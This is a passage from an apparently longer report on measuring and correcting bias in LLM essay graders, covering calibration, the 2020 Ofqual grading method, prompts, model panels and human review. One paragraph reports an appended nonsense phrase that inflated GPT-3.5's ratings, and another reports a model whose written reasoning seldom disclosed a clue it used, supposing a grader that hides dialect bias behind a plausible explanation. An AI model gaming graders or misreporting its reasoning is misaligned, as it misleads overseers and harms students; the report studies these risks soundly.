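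Some assumptions of the many-facet Rasch model suit language models poorly. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard version assumes all raters are equally consistent. But in the audit, the random variation between repeated scores was about six times as large for some language models as for others. Many extended versions still assume that a rater's severity does not depend on the order of the work, which is doubtful when a chatbot marks a whole class in one conversation.

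*Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that when ratings don't fit the statistical model, researchers should treat the misfit as information about the raters or the construct rather than adjust the model until it fits. The audit's ratings fitted badly because scores on separate criteria depended too strongly on one another. Sunkavalli therefore used the statistical model only as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. Because every language model had marked every Portuguese essay, the plain averages ranked the language models in the same order as the statistical model did.

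Rasch adjustment has the same limit as an offset. Each grader has a single severity α, so correcting for it applies the same correction to all of that grader's students. A researcher can add a term for each combination of grader and student group to measure differential severity. But if every grader marks group B down by the same amount, the loss will appear in the model as lower quality in group B's work.

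### After a model update

Calibration lasts only as long as the model stays the same. To catch a shift like the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, a school can have both versions score the same essays and test whether the average difference is zero:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √m)

d̄ is the average difference between the two versions' scores, s_d the standard deviation of the differences and m the number of essays. No human scores are necessary at this stage, but the school must have saved the old version's scores, because the company may withdraw it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

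Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would be enough to detect each of the four largest version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4–6% of cases. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would take about 100 essays. Across essays, the score differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a change of 19 points could be due to chance.

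Monitoring QWK also works, but less well. It detected the 133-point drop 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. QWK doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient, or by how much, which a school needs to know to correct the marks.

Once the monitor raises an alarm, the school can calculate a new offset from its anchor set. In Sunkavalli's simulation with 100 anchors, this reduced the false decline of 133 points to 0.1 on average, and the remaining error would have been within about 13 points for 95% of individual schools. The correction is this precise because both versions mark the same anchors, so errors in the human scores cancel out.

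A monitoring set of 20 essays is too small to show that an update has changed how the model treats one group. Suppose 10 of the essays come from each of two groups, and the differences between the two versions' scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 70 points. The estimated change in the gap between the groups then has a standard error of 31 points, so a change of less than about 65 points would usually go undetected.

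### Rescaling within a class or school

Human scores cost money, and a school may prefer to normalise. The usual way is to turn each mark into a standard score within its class and then place it on a common scale:

z = (S − class average) / class standard deviation

S′ = common average + common standard deviation × z

Normalising scores to a common mean and spread requires only the marks, but it assumes that every class is equally good on average and equally varied. This is seldom a reasonable assumption for real classes. It is reasonable if a district has divided a large number of essays at random between two models, because the two batches will be about equally good and any difference in their average marks must come from the models.

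Suppose essay marks at two schools are accurate and average 70 and 60. The district then shifts each school's marks so that both average 65. An essay marked 68 at the first school drops to 63, and one marked 62 at the second rises to 67, so the weaker essay now has the higher mark.

A class's average mark is the sum of the average quality of its work and the grader's average error, so subtracting the class average removes both. If groups of students attend different schools, rescaling each class's marks removes the gap between the groups whether it came from biased grading or better teaching, which can hide an inequality between the schools. If the groups are in the same class, rescaling leaves them in the same order and the same number of standard deviations apart, so any unfair gap between them remains.

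### England's grades in 2020

The best-known case of adjusting marks to fit a school involved grades given by teachers, not a language model. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. Their grades were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year, according to the exams regulator Ofqual's summary of its interim report. Ofqual also found that some schools had been more generous than others, and it wanted a given grade to mean the same everywhere.

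Ofqual (2020), in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, describes the method it chose. For each school, subject and grade, it predicted the share of students who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's students who had reached the grade in recent years.
- q is the share of the 2020 students who would reach it if they followed the national pattern for people with their earlier exam results.
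- p is the same prediction for the school's students in the recent years.
- r is the share of students whose earlier results were on record, using the lower of the figures for 2020 and the recent years.

In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's recent students got a B or better. The 2020 students had slightly stronger earlier results, so q was 43.7% and p was 38.3%, and r was 0.89. The prediction was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5%. The school had 35 students, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got a B or better. This calculation did not use the grades the teachers had proposed. A last step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

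The formula can limit exceptional students to the grades their school has achieved before. For example, a school might have had no recent A*s, and its past students might all have had middling earlier results, which led to an A* for 0.2% of people nationally. In 2020 it has 29 more such students and one with top earlier results, which led to an A* for 36.1%. The predicted A* rate is then 1.4% for the 2020 students (q) and 0.2% for past students (p), while the school's actual past rate (c) is zero. The formula therefore gives an A* to 1.2% of the 30 students, or about a third of one student, which rounds to zero. Unless the national adjustment happened to help, the student with top earlier results could not get an A*, however good their work.

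Ofqual knew about this danger and tried to find the students at risk before results day. Its later analysis, *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, flagged 0.4% of A-level entries using earlier results and 0.3% using teachers' grades. But nobody had sat the exam, so there was no way to know which of these entries had received the wrong grade. In an ordinary year, a student who does far better than their school's record gets the marks they earned.

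Schools with fewer than about 15 students in a subject had too few past results to predict grades, so Ofqual relied more on their teachers' grades, which were generous. Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, acknowledged in a statement to MPs, printed in FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco*, that this benefited private schools in particular. He added that standardisation as a whole still reduced their advantage over other schools.

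When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of about 700,000 teachers' grades had gone down and 2.2% had gone up, according to *Almost 40% of teacher A-level assessments downgraded*, a summary by AACRAO, an American association of university registrars. After a public outcry, Ofqual gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

The evidence that standardisation harmed poorer students as a group is weaker than the affair's reputation suggests. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reports that standardisation reduced poorer students' share of grades A* to C by more than that of other students, but their share of A* and A grades by less. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) notes that all four British exam regulators tested for wider gaps between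 groups and found none. It also points out that schools' past grades contain existing differences between groups, so a method that carries those grades forward also carries forward the differences, which a test for wider gaps would not flag.

A school that rescales an LLM grader's marks to its own past average would repeat Ofqual's mistake with less justification, because the LLM has the student's essay and Ofqual had no student work to assess.

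### A separate correction for each group

If a common correction can't close the gap, a school could give each group its own offset:

S′ = S + (H̄_g − S̄_g)

H̄_g and S̄_g are the average human and model scores for the anchor essays of group g. In the two-group example, group A would gain 0.8 points and group B 1.1, so both would average 4.0.

There appears to be no published test of this in LLM grading, and the nearest work concerns other tasks. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six after-the-fact corrections, including a separate calibration for each group, on systems that predict which students are in academic difficulty. It reports that ordinary calibration alone could not close the gaps between groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a stricter standard to LLMs that predict which answers people prefer. This standard, multicalibration, requires the average error to be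 close to zero in every group at every score level, and the groups may overlap. It would catch a grader that is fair to second-language writers on average but marks down the best of them. The paper defines its groups by attributes, but it does not establish whether the method would work for groups of students.

The first practical obstacle is that the school must know each student's group, and someone must decide which groups to correct for. A student may be Black, dyslexic and a second-language writer, and if each combination gets its own offset, there are soon very few anchors for estimating each one.

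The number of anchors matters more here than for a common offset. In the example, the random errors have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so estimating the gap between two groups to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 230 anchors per group. For the 11 first languages in the TOEFL essays, that is over 2,500 marked essays. If the true gap is 0.1 points, a correction based on fewer than about 60 anchors per group would on average leave a larger gap than it removed. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that small samples can prevent testing programmes from checking some groups, and points to Bayesian methods that give better estimates from small samples.

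The human scores also have to be fair. Suppose the model marks group B's essays correctly and the human raters mark them 0.3 points too low. A group offset would then take 0.3 points off every essay by group B. This would add the raters' bias to the model's scores, yet the usual comparison with human scores would show perfect agreement.

Correcting a group's average score can still leave individual students with unfair scores. In the earlier example, an informal construction lowers an essay's score by 0.5 points and appears in 40% of group B's essays and 10% of group A's. The average loss is 0.20 points in group B and 0.05 in group A, so the offsets add those amounts back to the scores in each group. The table shows how far each student's score then remains above or below the mark they deserve.

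| Student | Uses the construction | Does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Group B | −0.30 | +0.20 |

Both groups now have an average error of zero. But the students whom the model penalised are still well below their proper marks, and members of group B who lost nothing get a bonus. Two students who hand in the same essay get marks 0.15 points apart because of their group. An experiment that swapped the identity label on an essay would show that this system is biased.

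Critics have long made this objection to separate treatment. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German overview of fairness in AI, describes a hiring system that uses different thresholds for different genders. Such methods are sharply criticised, especially in the United States, because a rejected man might have been accepted with the same score if he had been a woman. They may also be unlawful. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban does not cover school marks, but other discrimination laws might, depending on the country and the characteristic. Extra time for disabled candidates, for instance, is widely accepted, though it changes the test conditions, not the score.

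Correcting for the feature that lowers the scores would be fairer than correcting for the group whose essays contain it more often. A school could compare the model's scores with those of human raters who ignore informality, as the rubric requires. If the raters score essays with the construction 0.5 points higher than the model does, relative to other essays, the school could add 0.5 points to every essay that contains it. This correction needs no information about the students, and identical essays get the same mark. In the example, it would close half of the gap between the groups.

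## What do changes to the prompt, the text or the model correct?

A school can also change the student's text, the prompt or the model before the grader produces a mark. Some of these changes bring marks closer to those of human raters, and one reduces halo. There is much less evidence that they narrow gaps between groups of students, and most of it comes from small models trained on marked essays, not from prompted chatbots.

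### Removing names and other identity cues

The simplest precaution is to leave out any information about the student that the rubric doesn't call for. No model can react to a race label it never receives. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compared a small essay scorer that received only the essay with a version that also received labels such as "economically disadvantaged". The labels raised scores for some groups, while the version without them showed no systematic bias.

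Deleting a name from the top of an essay is easy, but cues in the text are harder to remove. *HexEval* (2026), a system for assessing academics by their publications, first tries to hide their identities. In a test, a language model searched 100 publications for explicit cues such as names, employers and funding. The rate of such cues was .53 after conversion to plain text and still .52 after a program had applied fixed rules to delete them. It fell to zero only after a language model had also cleaned the texts, though the model used for the search may have missed some cues. Essays contain fewer such details than academic papers, but a school that relies on a simple find-and-replace program may remove fewer of them than it expects.

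Removing every clue to a student's identity can also damage an essay. The organisers of the ASAP competition replaced names in essays with placeholders, which keeps the sentences readable. But taking the church out of a personal essay about a grandmother's church would remove the essay's subject.

Removing identity cues leaves the student's writing style in place, and GPT-4o can sometimes infer a first language from it. Since recent models showed little reaction to names in hiring and lending, removing names may not change many marks. Removing race labels and descriptions of schools probably matters more. The school should still keep the identity data separately, because nobody can check the marks for gaps between groups without it.

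### Rewriting work into a common style

If graders mark down informal or non-native wording, a school could have a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before grading. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on student work. The closest material is a set of rewriting instructions in *Style over Substance?* (2026), which examines whether models that review research papers favour native-sounding English. To compare styles fairly, the researchers had a model rewrite papers at about the same length without changing any claim, result, number or citation.

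Such rules are harder to follow with student work, where the reasoning is often incomplete. For example, a rewriter might turn a history student's sentence "The government raise the tax and people was angry and then is the war" into the more fluent "The war broke out because the new tax angered the population." This adds a causal link that the student never stated, and causal explanation may be what the question tests. A rewriter can also drop a qualification that would have earned a mark. Rewriting makes no sense in a language exam, since it removes the grammar and vocabulary that the exam measures.

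The 116 physics answers from Hamburg would suit a first test, because an expert scored their physics and their language separately. Researchers could rewrite the answers and have experts score the physics again without access to the originals. If the experts' scores stayed the same and the models stopped underrating students with weaker language, rewriting would have worked. If the experts' scores rose, the rewriter would have improved the students' physics as well as their language.

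### Rubrics and instructions

A fuller rubric helps with some kinds of marking and harms others. Kucia and colleagues gave five open models either the full rubric or a brief prompt with only the scale and the names of any criteria. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five. The errors are average differences from the human scores, in points.

| Essays | Scores required | QWK, brief prompt | QWK, full rubric | Error, brief prompt | Error, full rubric |
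|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall, 1 to 6 | .53 | .60 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE | Six criteria, 1 to 5 | .32 | .24 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| DREsS | Three criteria, 1 to 5 | .41 | .39 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

All five models agreed more closely with human raters on the overall score when given the full rubric, but on the two sets with separate criteria, the full rubric lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria create competing demands. Having a model add detail may not help either. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites work in which agreement fell after a language model expanded human-written rubrics.

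The full rubric only slightly reduced the harshest marking. Llama scored grammar in the ELLIPSE essays 1.04 points too low with the brief prompt and 0.95 points too low with the full one. All the ELLIPSE writers were learning English. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model may have applied the standard of an ideal native speaker because the prompt did not mention who the writers were. Telling the model that the whole class is learning English might help, and it would treat all students in the class alike. However, they did not test this, and in the experiments on written feedback, an "English learner" label shifted comments towards spelling and away from evidence.

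Instructions to be fair are unreliable too, as Jadhav and colleagues found when models told to ignore style still marked down informal essays.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also have large effects. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* tested graders on two computer-science exams and found a collapse into very low marks that testing a single prompt would have missed. It advises against adopting a grader just because one prompt scored well. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tried 523 combinations of prompts and settings with 15 open models on 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. On 91 of 103 criteria, the best combination could replace one human rater without lowering agreement among the raters. But the best of so many combinations will have done well partly by luck, so a school that searches this way should check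 it on new answers.

### Example essays from varied groups

Many prompts include a few marked essays to show the model what each score looks like. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* proposes choosing these essays from students of varied backgrounds, which might make the model less sensitive to signs of a writer's background. The paper did not test this idea, and there seems to be no direct test elsewhere.

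Random selection often leaves a minority out. In that study, one writer in ten was a non-native speaker of English, so three essays chosen at random would include one by a non-native speaker only about 27% of the time.

Including an essay by an English learner among the examples in the prompt is not necessarily enough. If the only learner's essay is also the example of a low score, the prompt may strengthen the association between learners' mistakes and poor work. Giving two essays with the same score, one by a native speaker and one by a learner, at several points on the scale would be better. But covering the 11 first languages in the TOEFL collection at each of five score levels would take 55 essays. The scores on the examples also have to be fair, because the grader will copy any prejudice in them.

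### One criterion at a time

When a model scores several criteria in one reply, each score can depend on those it has already written. Scoring each criterion in a separate request prevents this.

Sunkavalli tested the method on 125 of the Portuguese essays with six of the cheaper models. The halo fell in five of the six models, and the median dropped from .31 to .16. Sunkavalli added this test after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory, but halving the median is a large effect for such a simple change.

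Some halo remains, probably because the grader still receives the whole essay. A model asked to score only the evidence still receives the weak grammar too, so a second-language writer could lose marks twice for the same mistakes. Sunkavalli measured only halo, so it is unclear whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. At the audit's average price of about 0.4 cents per request, making five requests instead of one would add less than two cents per essay.

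### Adding model-generated essays to the training data

A school or testing company can also train its own grader on marked essays. If few of those essays come from a particular group, the grader may score that group less accurately. Researchers at ETS have tried to fill such gaps with essays written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their grader was a small version of DeBERTa, a language model they trained on marked essays.

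Zhang and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of seven topics, on 912 to 1,447 student essays each. These scorers gave Asian and Pacific Islander students higher scores than human raters did. Adding GPT-written essays at every score level to the training data reduced this gap on all seven topics. On an essay about driverless cars, it fell from more than 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.1. Each topic's test set had only 15 to 43 of these students, so the individual figures are rough, but it is encouraging that the gap shrank every time.

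Agreement with human scores did not consistently rise or fall. On one topic, adding GPT-4o's essays lowered the QWK from .77 to .61. The generated essays also differ from students' work in ways that are hard to see. Scorers trained only on student essays agreed poorly with the intended scores of GPT-4's essays, with QWKs between .29 and .69.

Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, tried to produce essays for particular racial and ethnic groups. They gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays that had the same score and were written by students of the same group. They asked the model to guess the group and then write new essays in the same style at the same score. They sorted the new essays by whether the guess was right, excluded those modelled on White students' work, and added the rest to about 10,900 student essays. They trained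 scorers on the resulting data and tested them on 2,000 other student essays.

| Essays added | Number added | Overall SMD | Range of SMDs across groups | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.17 | .826 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 1,249 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 | .826 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | 2,764 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 | .829 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 1,182 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | .825 |
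| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 3,035 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 | .833 |

Every group's SMD was above the 0.10 threshold before the new essays were added and below it afterwards. The groups did not move closer together, although Badola and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in bias. The gap between the highest and lowest group SMD was 0.03 before and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. With only 98 Asian students in the test set, differences this small could easily be chance. White students' SMD also fell, from 0.14 to between −0.01 and 0.08, although none of the added essays were modelled on their work. The new essays seem to have removed a general leniency, and subtracting a constant from the finished scores could have done the same.

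This makes it less odd that the essays helped even when the model had guessed the wrong group. If the benefit was a general correction, it didn't depend on imitating a group well. A right guess was also largely a coincidence, because GPT-4 favoured "Asian" and GPT-4o favoured "White" in much the same proportions whichever group's work they had received. The essays with wrong guesses were still modelled on real work by the intended group, and there were more than twice as many of them as essays with right guesses.

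Badola and colleagues say they do not know which property of the generated text caused the improvement. Some of the improvement may be luck, because they report one scorer for each mixture and used the same 2,000 essays to select and test that scorer.

Collecting more real essays may be safer. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which large training sets could reduce bias against English learners, while small ones could distort scores. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma on only 480 essays, and gaps between first-language groups remained.

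### Training on matched pairs

Another approach changes how the grader learns. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, trained a larger version of DeBERTa on essays in groups of three. Each group contains an essay A, an essay P with nearly the same human score by a writer from the other language group, and an essay N with a clearly different score. Training minimises

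loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 1)

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two essays. The loss reaches zero only when the equally good essay is closer than the unequal one by at least 1. The model should therefore learn to group essays by quality, whatever the writer's first language. Afterwards the researchers trained it to turn these representations into scores.

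They compared the method with two older ones, re-weighting and adversarial training. Re-weighting makes each essay by an English learner count about 6.5 times as much in training. Adversarial training penalises the model when its internal representations reveal the writer's group. The gap below measures how much more the scorer underrated English learners than native speakers on essays that people scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

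| Training method | Gap | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.103 | .728 |
| Re-weighting | 0.094 | .732 |
| Adversarial | 0.071 | .701 |
| Matched pairs | 0.062 | .756 |

Matched pairs reduced the gap by about 40% and improved agreement with human scores. The scorer doesn't need information about a student's group, so unlike a separate offset for each group, it gives identical essays the same mark. It became slightly harsher overall, by about 0.03, which calibration could correct.

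The choice of essays makes the result less certain. All the native speakers' essays came from ASAP 2.0, but about two-thirds of the English learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, which has its own rubric and scale. Two essays with the same converted score may therefore differ in quality, and part of the gap may come from differences between the two tests. Repeating the comparison within ASAP 2.0 alone would show whether it does. Fan and Yun also have not yet tried the method on the larger models that schools usually prompt.

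### Panels of several models

Averaging the marks of several models works well against errors that are independent. Suppose each of k models has the same bias b and its own random error e. The error of their average is

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k

If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.55 points, averaging the scores of nine models reduces it to 0.55 / √9 = 0.18 points. The bias b does not change. If every model takes 0.3 points too much off group B's essays, so does the panel. If the models have different biases, the panel has their average.

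In Sunkavalli's audit, 11 of the 12 models were harsher than the human reference on the Portuguese essays, so the average of all 12 would still be 88 points too low. Six of the models were closer to the reference on their own. Baumartz and colleagues cite research in which combining models was not enough, but pairing two with opposite biases improved the results. A school needs human scores to find such a pair, and the pair may not suit other students. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, both Gemini models were harsher than people on the ninth-grade Estonian exam essays but not on the twelfth-grade ones.

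Random errors are rarely independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. Here ρ was .39, so nine models were worth 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On another set of sentences the best model was ahead by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

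Using more varied models may not remove the errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

Neither experiment involved student work, but models also share errors when they judge it. On the British psychology assignments, three models often erred in the same direction. Oketch and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar patterns of error across groups of English learners. Most of the gaps between groups were small, but averaging the two models would do little to remove them.

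### Comparing essays in pairs

A grader can also choose the better of two essays instead of scoring each one. Teachers already do this in comparative judgement, which *Pair2Score* (2026) describes as repeated comparisons that a statistical model turns into a scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that essay A beats essay B is

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

where θ is an essay's quality. If a grader undervalues both essays by the same amount, the probability stays the same, so general severity disappears. Differential severity does not. If the grader undervalues group B's essays by 0.3 on this scale, an essay from group B will beat an equally good one from group A only 43% of the time.

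Comparing work in pairs is a promising way to rank it. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study of five models in which ranking pairs of essays usually agreed with human scores better than other ways of prompting. *SoK* describes an experiment in which answers to legal tasks were written at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers put the levels in order almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely managed to with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' order better when it compared pairs. On American law exams, though, comparing pairs with a rubric worked only as well as scoring each answer with the same rubric.

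Graders that compare pairs of answers can favour the longer answer or the one in a particular position. *PsyScore* (2026), which compares pieces of written feedback, addresses position bias by judging each pair twice, once in each order. Comparing every pair in a class of 30 essays this way takes 870 requests, though a school could compare only a sample of the pairs.

A ranking also doesn't show which essays pass, and spreading the grades over the whole scale would favour weak classes, as rescaling within a class does. Including a few essays with trusted human scores in the comparisons would avoid both problems.

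Comparing essays may put particular groups at greater risk than scoring each essay separately, since models show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. *Rank-Then-Score* (2025), which trains one model to rank essays and another to score them, warns that its method may reinforce a preference for writers with certain first languages. A school could check for this by pairing essays that human raters scored equally, one from each group, and counting how often the model prefers each group's essay. With 400 pairs, a win rate of 43% would be clearly distinguishable from the 50% expected without bias.

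## Can human review and regulation catch what remains?

Offsets, better prompts and panels of models can all leave a gap in marks between groups of students, and schools and regulators mostly count on people to catch it. People are good at spotting a mark that makes no sense for a particular essay, but they can't see the gap unless somebody compares many marks. How a school divides the work between people and the model therefore matters a great deal.

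### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose an LLM grader gives whole-number scores on a 6-point scale and marks half of group B's essays one point too low, which lowers the group's average by half a point. A reviewer who opens one of these essays finds a 3 that could have been a 4, and two careful examiners often differ by that much. The reviewer can't tell from that essay alone that many other students in group B also lost a point, while students in group A did not.

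Other faults are visible in a single piece of work. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) describes an experiment in which adding the words "continuous superexcellently conformant uncontradictory" to the end of summaries raised GPT-3.5's average rating from 3.02 to 4.85 out of 5. A human reader would notice such a phrase at once.

**A person marks with AI advice.** The teacher reads every essay and can correct obvious misreadings. But if the teacher gives the model's suggestion a weight of w, the final marks contain a mixture of two gaps:

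final gap = w × model's gap + (1 − w) × teacher's own gap

If an unbiased teacher gives the model's mark a weight of 0.6, the half-point gap shrinks to 0.3. The final marks will also agree with the model's partly because the teacher saw the model's marks first, so a later comparison will make the model look better than it is. Teachers could avoid this by recording their own mark before seeing the model's, though they would save less time.

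**The model marks and people spot-check.** Re-marking 5% of the essays corrects only those essays. Spot checks are mainly useful for measuring the model's errors, which requires a random sample and checkers who don't know the model's marks. Suppose human and model marks each have a standard deviation of 1 point and correlate at 0.7, the usual minimum. The differences between them then have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. In a year group of 1,000 with a fifth of the students in group B, a 5% sample contains about 10 essays from group B and would detect the half-point gap only about four times in ten. Choosing 25 essays from each group would raise that to six in ten.

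Some systems send people only the answers on which the model reports low confidence. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, describes an unnamed project that worked this way and reached more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks. This should help with answers that are hard for the model to score, but it won't catch answers in informal English that the model marks too harshly with high confidence. The overall agreement rate also doesn't show which students' answers were marked differently from the benchmark.

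**A person and the model mark each essay independently.** If their marks differ by more than a point, a second person decides the mark. Otherwise, the student gets the average. In the example, if the two marks are equally noisy, about 21% of group A's essays and 30% of group B's would go to the second person. The model would have given the lower mark in half of those cases in group A and in nine out of ten in group B. A school that recorded these disagreements by group could therefore find the bias as part of its ordinary marking.

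Student appeals can correct a serious mistake, but students seldom appeal against a mark that is too high, and a student can't tell from one mark that a whole group has lost points. Appeals can also widen the gap between groups if one group appeals more often. Suppose 100 students in each group wrongly lose a point, and 20 appeal in group A but only five in group B. If all the appeals succeed, group A regains 20 points and group B regains five.

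The table uses the same assumptions to show how much of the half-point gap would remain under each of the other arrangements. In the right-hand column, the human markers also mark group B too low, by 0.2 points.

| Arrangement | Gap left if people are unbiased | Gap left if people are biased by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model with 5% spot checks | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Person with AI advice | 0.30 | 0.38 |
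| Two independent marks, disagreements referred | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Person alone | 0 | 0.20 |

Human review narrows the gap here because the reviewers are less biased than the model. If they were more biased, all of these arrangements would widen it.

### Do people follow the machine's mark?

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exams regulator Ofqual, Joanna Williamson (2026) warns that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, especially when most of what they check is correct and they can skip the thinking the original task required. (She is not the Williamson whose framework supplies the thresholds for automated scoring.) In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) also name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a significant challenge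 for educational testing.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 45%.

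We can't tell from these figures how far teachers would follow a suggested mark. Teachers may trust their own judgement of an essay more than a radiologist trusts a first reading of a scan. But they have less reason to overrule a suggested 3 when both 3 and 4 are defensible. A school could measure the effect by randomly raising or lowering some suggestions by a point in a trial with old essays. If teachers' marks moved by 0.6 points on average, w would be 0.6.

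Reading the model's reasons is a weak safeguard. Morley and Walland cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 received a clue that changed its answer. On one set of questions, the model's written reasoning revealed that it had used the clue only 30% of the time on average. A model grading student work could likewise lower a mark because of dialect and give a convincing explanation that attributes the lower mark to weak evidence.

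### Are human markers less biased?

Researchers have run identity-swap experiments on human markers too. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020), Quinn asked 1,549 American teachers to judge a short piece of writing by a second-grader. The writer's brother was called either Dashawn, a name that suggests a Black family, or Connor, which suggests a White one. Teachers were about five percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at or above grade level. With about 775 teachers per version, a difference that large would arise by chance roughly one time in 20, so the evidence is not overwhelming. When teachers used a rubric with clearer criteria, Quinn found no evidence of bias.

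Hanna and Linden's *Discrimination in Grading* (2012) randomly assigned an age, sex and caste to the cover sheets of children's exams, which teachers in India then graded. Teachers scored exams 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower when the cover sheet gave a lower caste. This gap is below the 0.10 threshold for subgroups and about as small as the effect of names on recent models in hiring.

British exam research has mostly found no bias. Morley and Walland, who work for the exam organisation Cambridge University Press & Assessment, review several studies:

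- Massey (1983) found no significant effect of students' sex on English literature marks.
- Baird (1998) varied names and handwriting in A-level chemistry and English literature and found no gender bias.
- Greatorex and Bell (2002) considered sex bias unlikely to affect GCSE grades, the results that students in England usually receive at 16.
- Birch and colleagues (2016) found no difference in the comments on undergraduate essays with male and female names, though only a few examiners took part.

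Morley and Walland give no margins of error for these results, so it is hard to tell whether the studies could have detected a gap of 0.1 standard deviations. Most of the studies are also more than 20 years old. Still, the results fit Quinn's finding that a clear rubric reduces bias, because exam boards train their examiners to apply detailed mark schemes.

Morley and Walland argue that human examiners have more potential to be trustworthy than LLM graders. In their view, an examiner's explanation of a mark deserves more trust than an LLM's, and examiners belong to a system of training, monitoring and public accountability. Examiners can also notice their own prejudices and try to correct for them.

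This is a good argument for keeping a person responsible, but it is less convincing as evidence that the marks will be fair. Williamson notes that people can't give complete and faithful accounts of their own decisions either. Training examiners to agree can also entrench a shared prejudice. If every senior examiner undervalues the phrasing of second-language writers, a new examiner who marks it fairly will seem to need correcting.

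Replacing the model with a person helps most when the person is a trained examiner with a clear rubric and no information about the student. A teacher who knows the class and makes a quick overall judgement may be no fairer than the model. Anonymity doesn't hide the student's language, which can influence people as well as models. Morley and Walland suggest testing whether any rater, human or machine, is harsher on one group, and a school could apply that test to both.

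### The rules in England

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) says this is because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions and because AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* notes that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" and that the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark for a regulated qualification. The rule does not cover everyday homework.

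Williamson keeps this position in her January 2026 paper, but considers the use of AI as the sole or main marker a hypothetical case worth studying. She sees principled arguments for accepting it under the right conditions, though current evidence doesn't support a general case for it in high-stakes qualifications. Exam boards would need evidence for each qualification, its students and its types of question, and agreement with human marks would not be enough.

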